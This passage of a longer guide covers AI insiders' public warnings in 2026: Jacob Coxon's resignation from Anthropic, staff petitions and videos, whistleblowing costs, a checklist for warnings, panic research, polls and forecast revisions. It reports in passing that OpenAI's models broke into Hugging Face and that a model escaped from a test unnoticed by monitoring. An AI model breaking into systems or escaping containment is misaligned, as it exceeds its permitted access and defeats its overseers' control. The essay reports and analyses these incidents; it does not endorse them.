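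Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares Coxon's warning with earlier ones from two employees who resigned. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon had better timing, because by September 2026 most Americans had turned against data centres. He also describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to trust him more than Sharma, and an employee planning a warning can't count on reaching as many people.

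Three of Coxon's colleagues, the Anthropic safety researchers Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly backed his account while still working at the company. Marks wrote that employees are more worried the more senior they are. An outsider couldn't have made that claim about the company, though Marks gave no figures for it.

Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's risks and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. OpenAI referred reporters to a recent essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the danger, and said it had slowed or paused some of its work. In the statements Ghaffary quotes, neither company disputes what Coxon said about its staff. Within days Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

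On 5 October Coxon testified to New York's City Council, along with the former insiders Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo. He told the council that AI companies move fast and fix things later, which works for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. Menin then asked the companies' representatives to estimate the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer didn't know, and said it didn't matter whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 20% because none was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's standard was that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it. That is very strict, but without an estimate of the risk, the council could not tell whether OpenAI was meeting it.

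### The complaint that Coxon offered no proof

Several journalists thought Coxon had frightened people without informing them. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and expected Coxon's posts to create more anxiety than change. She quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that terrible policy would follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anyone, because he had revealed no private information or specific wrongdoing.

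Krietzberg's description is accurate, but Coxon's complaint was mostly about things that are legal. Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argues that the companies do real safety work but not enough for the pressure they are under, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He therefore couldn't prove most of his complaint with evidence of lawbreaking.

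She could, however, measure a lorry's stopping distance. Lawful practices leave evidence too, and Coxon offered little of it. When he said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, he was predicting this rather than reporting something he had seen. If he had seen a team shorten a safety check to meet a launch date, he could have asked a lawyer whether he was allowed to describe it. Publishing screenshots and emails, as Forlini suggested, would probably have broken his confidentiality agreement.

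Forlini also complained that he hadn't told the public what to do. This is partly unfair, because his thread, reproduced at length in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, mentioned agreements between American companies to control their pace, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he didn't explain who should impose the ban or how anyone would enforce it. He became more specific in October, when he told the council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that frontier development had to slow down. In November, when far fewer people were listening than in September, he said that Anthropic should refuse to let AI build new generations of itself.

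Forlini still disagreed that Coxon had done more harm than good. She thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak, perhaps partly because he set a low standard of proof.

### The frominside.ai videos

Later in September, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on frominside.ai. The project was meant to reach people who don't follow AI researchers on social media. Nanda, who had signed the 2024 letter and the July petition, took part. So did Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI and said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

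The newest material was about life inside the companies. Staff said their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, The Standard reports. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, described constant reorganisations at some companies. She said OpenAI had become more divided into separate groups before she left, and that this made it harder to influence the technology's direction. This is the first-hand testimony about how a company works that Coxon's critics had asked for, but the speakers produced no documents. Palisade also chose whom to record, so viewers can't tell how typical they are.

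Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, used the project to dispute their executives' main excuse for not slowing down, which is that it requires an agreement among rivals. He said they exaggerate this and "could just stop unilaterally". The videos came out when AI was already front-page news, so their effect is hard to separate from that of Coxon's posts.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

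Some readers reasonably suspect that warnings about AI serve the companies building it. Saying that a product could kill everyone makes it sound powerful, which impresses investors, and frightened governments may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. If these readers were right, we would expect the people giving warnings to profit from them and to sound calmer in private.

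Coxon did not profit from Anthropic's success, because he left two months before any of his shares there were due to vest. But he kept shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of gambling with people's lives. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him about them at Stanford in November, he called them "blood money" and added, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

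The best evidence of sincerity comes from what employees say to one another, because nobody would advertise to customers that way. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that he had taken the group chat public. The Irish Times also reports that workers at several companies had been meeting at private dinners and in encrypted chats to discuss the danger.

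The theory fits the companies better than it fits their staff. One company's chief executive signed the July petition and another company helped to word it, but it required no immediate sacrifice from either. Altman seemed aware of the problem when he said any slowdown would have to avoid feeling like collusion or "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

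Altman later said it would be unwise for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. His statement is only weak evidence that OpenAI hadn't spread fear to impress investors. A company doing that would be unlikely to delay taking their money, but Nolan had already reported on 9 September that OpenAI's plans had slipped towards 2027. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public, so the warnings evidently didn't scare its investors away.

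Sincere people can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer may have been sincere. Showing that a warning isn't an advertisement removes one reason to ignore it, but the listener still has to examine the argument.

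### Staying or leaving

An employee who stays can keep learning what the company is doing and may be able to improve it. She also keeps taking its money for work she may consider reckless. If she leaves, she can speak more freely, but her knowledge will soon be out of date.

Coxon isn't sure he was right to leave. He said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. He also claimed that AI companies only pay "lip service" to slowing down, to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If so, employees have some power over their employer because they might leave, and each of them gives it up by leaving. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, similarly encouraged those who remained to ask how to use their leverage. She was announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

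People can also leave one company without leaving the industry. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic and signed the July petition as an employee there. A tester who can still get the alarm repaired has a good reason to stay, but she should leave if her managers want her to tell the public that the alarm worked.

### Speaking alone or together, named or anonymously

Larger groups have tended to make milder requests. Coxon, writing alone, could call for whatever he believed in. The thirteen signatories of 2024 agreed on four fairly precise requests. The 1,134 signatories of 2026 agreed that a government should support an effort to develop tools. A large group shows that a worry is common, although colleagues' judgments aren't all independent. A company also can't easily dismiss hundreds of staff at once.

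An employee can sign a cautious joint statement and also publish her own stronger view, as Coxon did. Seventy of the signatories left public comments on the petition, including Gao, whose comment was much blunter than the text he signed.

Readers can check a named person's job, record and financial interests, but if she is anonymous, they have to trust whoever vouches for her. Employees may be less afraid to give their names than they were in 2024, when every serving OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. Two years later, 267 people, almost a quarter of the petition's signatories, were still anonymous, even though some of the industry's most senior people had signed by name. The anonymous signatories may have worried about future employers or strangers online. A worried employee can give her name to a journalist or organiser who confirms that she holds the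 job she claims, and ask them to withhold it from everyone else.

### What speaking has cost people

Financial losses have varied widely. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Coxon gave up the Anthropic shares he would have earned by staying two more months. He has not said what his OpenAI shares are worth, but he could have kept them. Two months after resigning, he said he felt "fine", although an AFP reporter who met him noticed that he occasionally stared into space.

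*How to Stay Healthy and Well* gives a much darker account, in which an anonymous author says that a leader of a frontier developer made a veiled threat. One large law firm after another then declined the case, apparently because a senior executive had already consulted each firm and told it just enough to create a conflict of interest. A smaller firm eventually took the case. The author was living on savings and had priced bodyguards at thousands of dollars a day. Nobody can check this account without knowing who wrote it or which company it concerns. Its most useful advice, which holds even if the author misread the threat, is to find a lawyer early and get written confirmation that the firm has no conflict before telling it anything.

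Kim's and Aschenbrenner's accounts are also disputed or untested, and people who spoke without suffering for it have less reason to describe the experience. These cases show that retaliation is a serious possibility, but not how often it happens. Organisations have begun to offer help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed employees of frontier developers about what stops them from speaking, and offers them independent support (Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*). Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers part of any fine that a company pays after they report a violation. This could help Kim if his claims are true and the law covers them, but not someone like Coxon, who reported no violation.

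### A checklist for a warning

Before she publishes anything, an employee can check her draft against these points:

1. Separate fact from belief. "The alarm failed" is a fact, and "we will lose control of these systems" is a belief. Coxon's most famous sentence was a factual claim about what AI developers believe, but many readers took it as a claim about what AI will do.
2. State the basis. She should explain what she saw herself, what colleagues told her and what she read in the news. If she saw no wrongdoing, she should say so in the first post, before an interviewer asks.
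3. Remove hazardous detail. Readers need to know that a safeguard failed, but not how to make it fail again. Someone with the right expertise should check this before she publishes.
4. Name the action she wants and who should take it. "Slow down" is too vague. "The state should require an outside test of the monitoring before the company trains its next model" gives a legislator something to write down.
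5. Disclose her interests. These include shares, job offers, book contracts and any organisation that is paying her or helping her to speak. It is much better to volunteer them than to have a professor ask about them on a stage.

The tester's own statement could be short:

"I tested AI models at this company for three years and left in October. The company has reported that one of its models escaped from a test in June. It has not said whether its monitoring raised an alarm, and I am asking it to tell the public. I also believe that nobody could reliably contain a much stronger model, though some of my former colleagues disagree. I want the state to require an outside test of the monitoring before the company trains its next model. I raised this with my manager in July and with the board in August. I still own shares in the company, and I would probably lose money if it slowed down."

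Any careful reader of the company's report could have asked about the alarm, but because she is an employee, her question also hints at inside knowledge. Her lawyer should therefore read the statement first.

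## What happens after people are told

Suppose the lawyer approves the tester's statement and she posts it. Her former manager may say that she will cause a panic. Officials often give this reason for silence. Early in the COVID pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and he later said he had wanted to avoid panic. Audiences have learned from films to accept this reason. In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, experts race to stop an outbreak in New Orleans without letting the city find out, and Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated the story ever since.

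### Why panic is rare

People use the word "panic" for almost any strong fear, but sociologists who study disasters usually mean fleeing without thinking or caring what happens to anyone else. E. L. Quarantelli's *The Sociology of Panic* (2001) drew on decades of fieldwork that had found very little of this behavior. The Disaster Research Center, which he helped to found, studied more than 500 events and concluded that panic had hardly any practical importance, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. When panic does occur, it usually involves only a few people, is soon over, and does not spread.

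People usually panic only when they believe all at once that they are about to be trapped in a confined space, that the exits are closing, that running is the only way to survive, and that nobody will help them. A fire in a crowded nightclub can meet all of these conditions, but a flood or an earthquake rarely does. People with no way out, such as miners trapped behind a rockfall, don't tend to panic either.

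Survivors may describe an orderly escape as panic. A construction worker on the 34th floor of the World Trade Center in 2001 remembered "a mass panic" in the stairwell. Clarke (2002) argues in *Panic* that the evacuation succeeded largely because people did not lose control. Most people below the floors the planes hit got out alive, and many helped strangers on the way down.

Officials' fear of panic can also do harm. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) uses the 2001 anthrax attacks and other cases to argue that people in power may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. The paper calls its argument "evocative, not definitive", and the evidence is a set of examples rather than a count of how often this happens. But it is a good reason to ask a manager who predicts panic exactly what he expects people to do.

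Extinction by AI is more like the rockfall than the nightclub, because there is no exit to fight over and no moment when everyone has to run. The disaster studies mostly describe behaviour over hours or days, so they are less helpful for understanding how a slow, uncertain danger affects people. Someone who hears that AI may kill her within ten years could worry for all ten, give up on her plans, or forget about it within days.

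Smaller AI dangers could still set off a rush. If a company announced that its agents had broken into a bank, each customer would have a reason to withdraw her money before the others did, even if she was calm. That could justify waiting a few hours or days before telling customers, but not keeping quiet about the risks of AI in general.

### Opinion before and after the warnings

The public heard three prominent warnings in the summer of 2026. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI workers published their petition a week later, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Afterwards, the mother of the Tom's Guide journalist who wrote *How AI 'Could kill us all'* texted to ask, "Why would that researcher say that?"

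Few comparable polls on AI exist, but three pollsters asked a question before some or all of these warnings and repeated it afterwards. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). It repeated the question in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, with a sample of 1,202 people (Cumhuriyet, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*).

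Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in August and again in the four days to 20 September, when it polled 1,277 people (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). YouGov has asked for several years how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In November 2023, 43% of the 1,989 adults it asked were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals' and conservatives' answers in 2023 and September 2026.

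| Pollster and answer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | +19 |
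| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 |

With samples of this size, a result can easily move two or three points by chance, so neither the Quinnipiac change nor the Reuters/Ipsos one is good evidence that opinion moved. Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, so someone newly afraid of extinction might not change their answer. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison begins after the Hugging Face break-in and the petition, so it only measures changes from August onwards.

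The rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, but it could have happened at any time in three years. Other polls suggest that Americans were already worried before July. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose 11 points in the year to March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% of adults surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 but no higher than in 2023.

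Two other results from that autumn are higher. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Each poll was taken at one point in time, so neither can show by itself how much opinion had changed.

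The 73% also doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect to die, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. When an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked about the size of the risk, only 33% called the risk of extinction high, compared with 73% for the risk of AI hacking secure computers (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

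### Why the polls can't show what the warnings did

Even a large change between August and September would not prove that Coxon or anyone else had caused it. Americans were also reading about job losses, arguing over data centres and listening to candidates in the midterm elections. People may have become more worried because of what an AI did in the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than because an employee said he was afraid.

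There is also no comparable group of people whom the news didn't reach. By 20 September, 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The other 31% probably differ from them in other ways, such as how much they care about politics. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Their results make it plausible that the September warnings had some effect, but can't be used to estimate its size.

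YouGov's figures also suggest that two audiences can react very differently to a warning. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. The politicians they listen to had taken opposite sides. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, while President Trump said America should lead the AI race, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes. Liberals may have followed Sanders, or they may simply have come to distrust large companies more. An insider who wants both groups to listen would be wise to find people each group already trusts and ask them to repeat her warning.

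### Indifference

Before the July warnings, many people accepted that AI might kill everyone but gave it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Most of them, 25% of all respondents, didn't rank AI among their two most important issues, and about 2% did. The title's "don't care" is a little harsh, because voters who think nothing can be done may care about extinction but vote on other issues, such as rent.

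Some commentators saw the same attitude after Coxon's warning. The Indian Express's *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* suggested that most people would wonder what the fuss was about, since they already live with nuclear weapons and melting glaciers. James Hammitt, a risk analyst at Harvard, expected more alarm. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. The two views are compatible if people fear a new danger for a while and then get used to it, as many did with nuclear war.

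The public's demands in September were fairly moderate, and most people did not call for a ban. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

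### Frightened parents and battery packs

National percentages don't show who was most distressed by the warnings. Shammas interviewed several of these people for CNN in September, in a story that Vesti.bg also published in Bulgarian. Molly Kinder, the mother who stopped in the street, cleared her schedule that morning and wrote a long series of posts about her fears. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, described the worry as a constant low noise at the back of her mind. She said she had to believe in a future for her family, and she was trying to concentrate on her son, who sings to her. Parents on online forums wrote that they felt guilty for having children.

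A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington with Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked what they were doing about the danger. She cried in every meeting. The parents in this news story were frightened, but they wrote, lobbied and looked after their children, and nobody panicked. The story can't show how common such parents are, because a reporter looking for frightened parents will find them.

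The public's alarm was a relief to David Krueger, a computer scientist who has feared human extinction for more than 15 years. He told CNN that he felt more hopeful than he could remember feeling in that time.

In November some households began to prepare. The New York Times published Ron Lieber's article on planning for an AI emergency on the 21st, nearly a week before Jurkovic asked his relatives to store food and water. In *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, Palfrey (2026) writes that friends and family sent him "a pile of emails" with the article attached. Palfrey, who runs the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had a new battery pack charging in his dining room by the end of the month. He guesses that batteries and road atlases sold well, but he has no sales figures.

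### Measured worry, and what clinicians advise

Surveys from before the warnings give some idea of how many people were already afraid. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) questioned 2,000 people in Britain, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI. In the United States that month, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose any words from a list that described their feelings about advances in AI. 47% chose "concerned", 23% "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". These answers aren't evidence of an anxiety disorder, and they can't show how many people lost sleep.

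It is also hard to guess who will be worried. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, compared people's concerns about AI with their age, sex, politics and other characteristics. Together, these explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Women and more spiritual people worried slightly more. The tester can't tell by looking at a neighbour whether her warning will keep him awake, so she should ask him a few days later whether it has.

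The North Carolina mother is a therapist, and asked CNN not to name her because she didn't want her fear to affect her patients. Therapists who treat people frightened of AI have to rely on what they know about treating other worries. Britain's National Health Service suggests setting aside a short "worry time" each day and separating problems a person can act on from hypothetical ones. Psychologists commonly advise people to limit how often they check the news, keep exercising and seeing friends, and take practical action where they can. If worry disrupts sleep or work for weeks, the person should see a doctor. For persistent anxiety that self-help hasn't relieved, British clinical guidelines recommend cognitive behavioural therapy, applied relaxation or medication.

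Part of that therapy is poorly suited to fears about AI. Therapists often help anxious patients see that they are overestimating a danger, but a therapist can't honestly tell someone that Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate is irrational. The therapist can still ask what the patient has achieved by reading about AI risk for six hours a day. A patient can enjoy an evening with her children without first deciding that AI is safe.

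### What companies and governments did next

Dario Amodei published his call for slower development within days of Coxon's resignation. The Blaze writes that warnings from current and former employees prompted the call. The warnings may well have affected its timing, but Amodei had signed the July petition six weeks earlier, so Coxon can't have given him the idea that the world might need to slow down. A chief executive who fears losing worried staff also has a reason to agree with them in public.

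On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary commitments. According to The Pulse of NH, Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and described the document as a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

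The order of events doesn't prove that Coxon's posts led to outside audits, because other pressures could each have produced the agreement without him. Trump had an election in five weeks and polls showing that most voters wanted safety standards. The companies had just had a series of embarrassing accidents, and they may have preferred voluntary commitments to a law. A draft from before September would weaken the case for Coxon's influence, while testimony from the negotiators that his warning changed what they were willing to sign would strengthen it.

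Congress did much less. The House was in recess until November, so members who had called for action in September had little chance to vote on anything. An employee planning a warning may achieve more with a specific request to a committee that is working on a bill than with a frightening post that reaches a hundred million people during a recess.

### What concealment costs

In the same September poll, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People distrust executives for many reasons, so the figure can't be attributed to the late disclosures of that summer. Older cases show more clearly what happens when people discover someone has played down a danger.

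From the late 1980s, during an outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. An official inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. But they had been so anxious to prevent an overreaction that they reassured people too much. When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and found it harder to believe what the government said about other risks.

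Trust is easier to lose than to regain. In a 1993 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news stories about a local nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news that made a large difference was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down. The students were reacting to invented stories, but the result suggests that an AI company would gain more trust by giving outsiders some power over it than by publishing a year of reassuring reports.

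### What false alarms cost

False alarms can also reduce trust. The best evidence comes from weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But after two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on whether residents evacuated for the next storm, and they seemed to accept that hurricanes change course.

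Warnings may work better when they include a probability. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt roads against ice. People trusted the advice somewhat less when it had often been wrong. They followed it more and made better decisions when it came with the chance of frost. A forecast of a 30% chance of ice is still reasonable if the road turns out to be dry.

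Warnings about AI are harder to judge than frost forecasts. A frost forecaster can build a record over hundreds of forecasts, but nobody can check even one forecast of extinction in time to use the result. Listeners therefore judge the latest warning by earlier ones from other people. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an article in The American Conservative, is an example. Its writer grew up practising for nuclear war under a school desk and thought it would be a miracle if he reached his tenth birthday. Later he heard that climate change would wipe everyone out within ten years, and then within twenty. These warnings made him sceptical about AI, though he says that is changing.

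A neighbour is right to discount a confident prediction of disaster once its deadline has passed. The nuclear war he feared as a child is different, since it may have been a serious risk even though it didn't happen. An AI insider can protect her later warnings by stating the event, the odds and the deadline from the start. If she says there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and it doesn't happen, her neighbour will have less reason to call her a liar than if she had said "we're all going to die".

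### Changing a forecast in public

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has had to move the dates in its warnings both earlier and later. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills them. Kokotajlo thought at the time that 2028 was a better central guess, but many readers took the title as the prediction. In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted the full automation of programming several years later than its earlier model had, and critics treated the change as a retreat.

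On 10 November 2026 the group again moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless the world deliberately and substantially slows development. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

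Forecasters who learn something new should sometimes become more alarmed and sometimes less. If a forecaster can already tell that she will raise her estimate next year, she should raise it today. Someone who saw only the headlines could conclude from the yearly changes that forecasters know nothing, but a group that only ever moved in one direction would deserve more suspicion, because it might be releasing its real opinion a little at a time.

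The group made its revision fairly easy to judge by dating it, naming the milestone, and stating both the condition and the main evidence. The title it chose in 2025 was less helpful, because readers remember a year on a cover much more easily than the uncertainty inside. Anyone who revises a warning should repeat the old number beside the new one and leave the old version online. They should also announce good news as prominently as bad, which is harder because newspapers are less interested in reporting that a researcher has become slightly less worried.

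The tester told the plumber that she would lower her estimate a lot if much stronger agents worked for two years without a break-in. If they do, and outside testers have tried hard to catch them, she should go back and tell him: "Two years ago I said one in ten. I'd now say one in thirty, because what I feared most hasn't happened and people have looked for it properly. I'd still like the companies to report their accidents." If he remembers the first conversation, he will have a reason to listen the next time she is worried.
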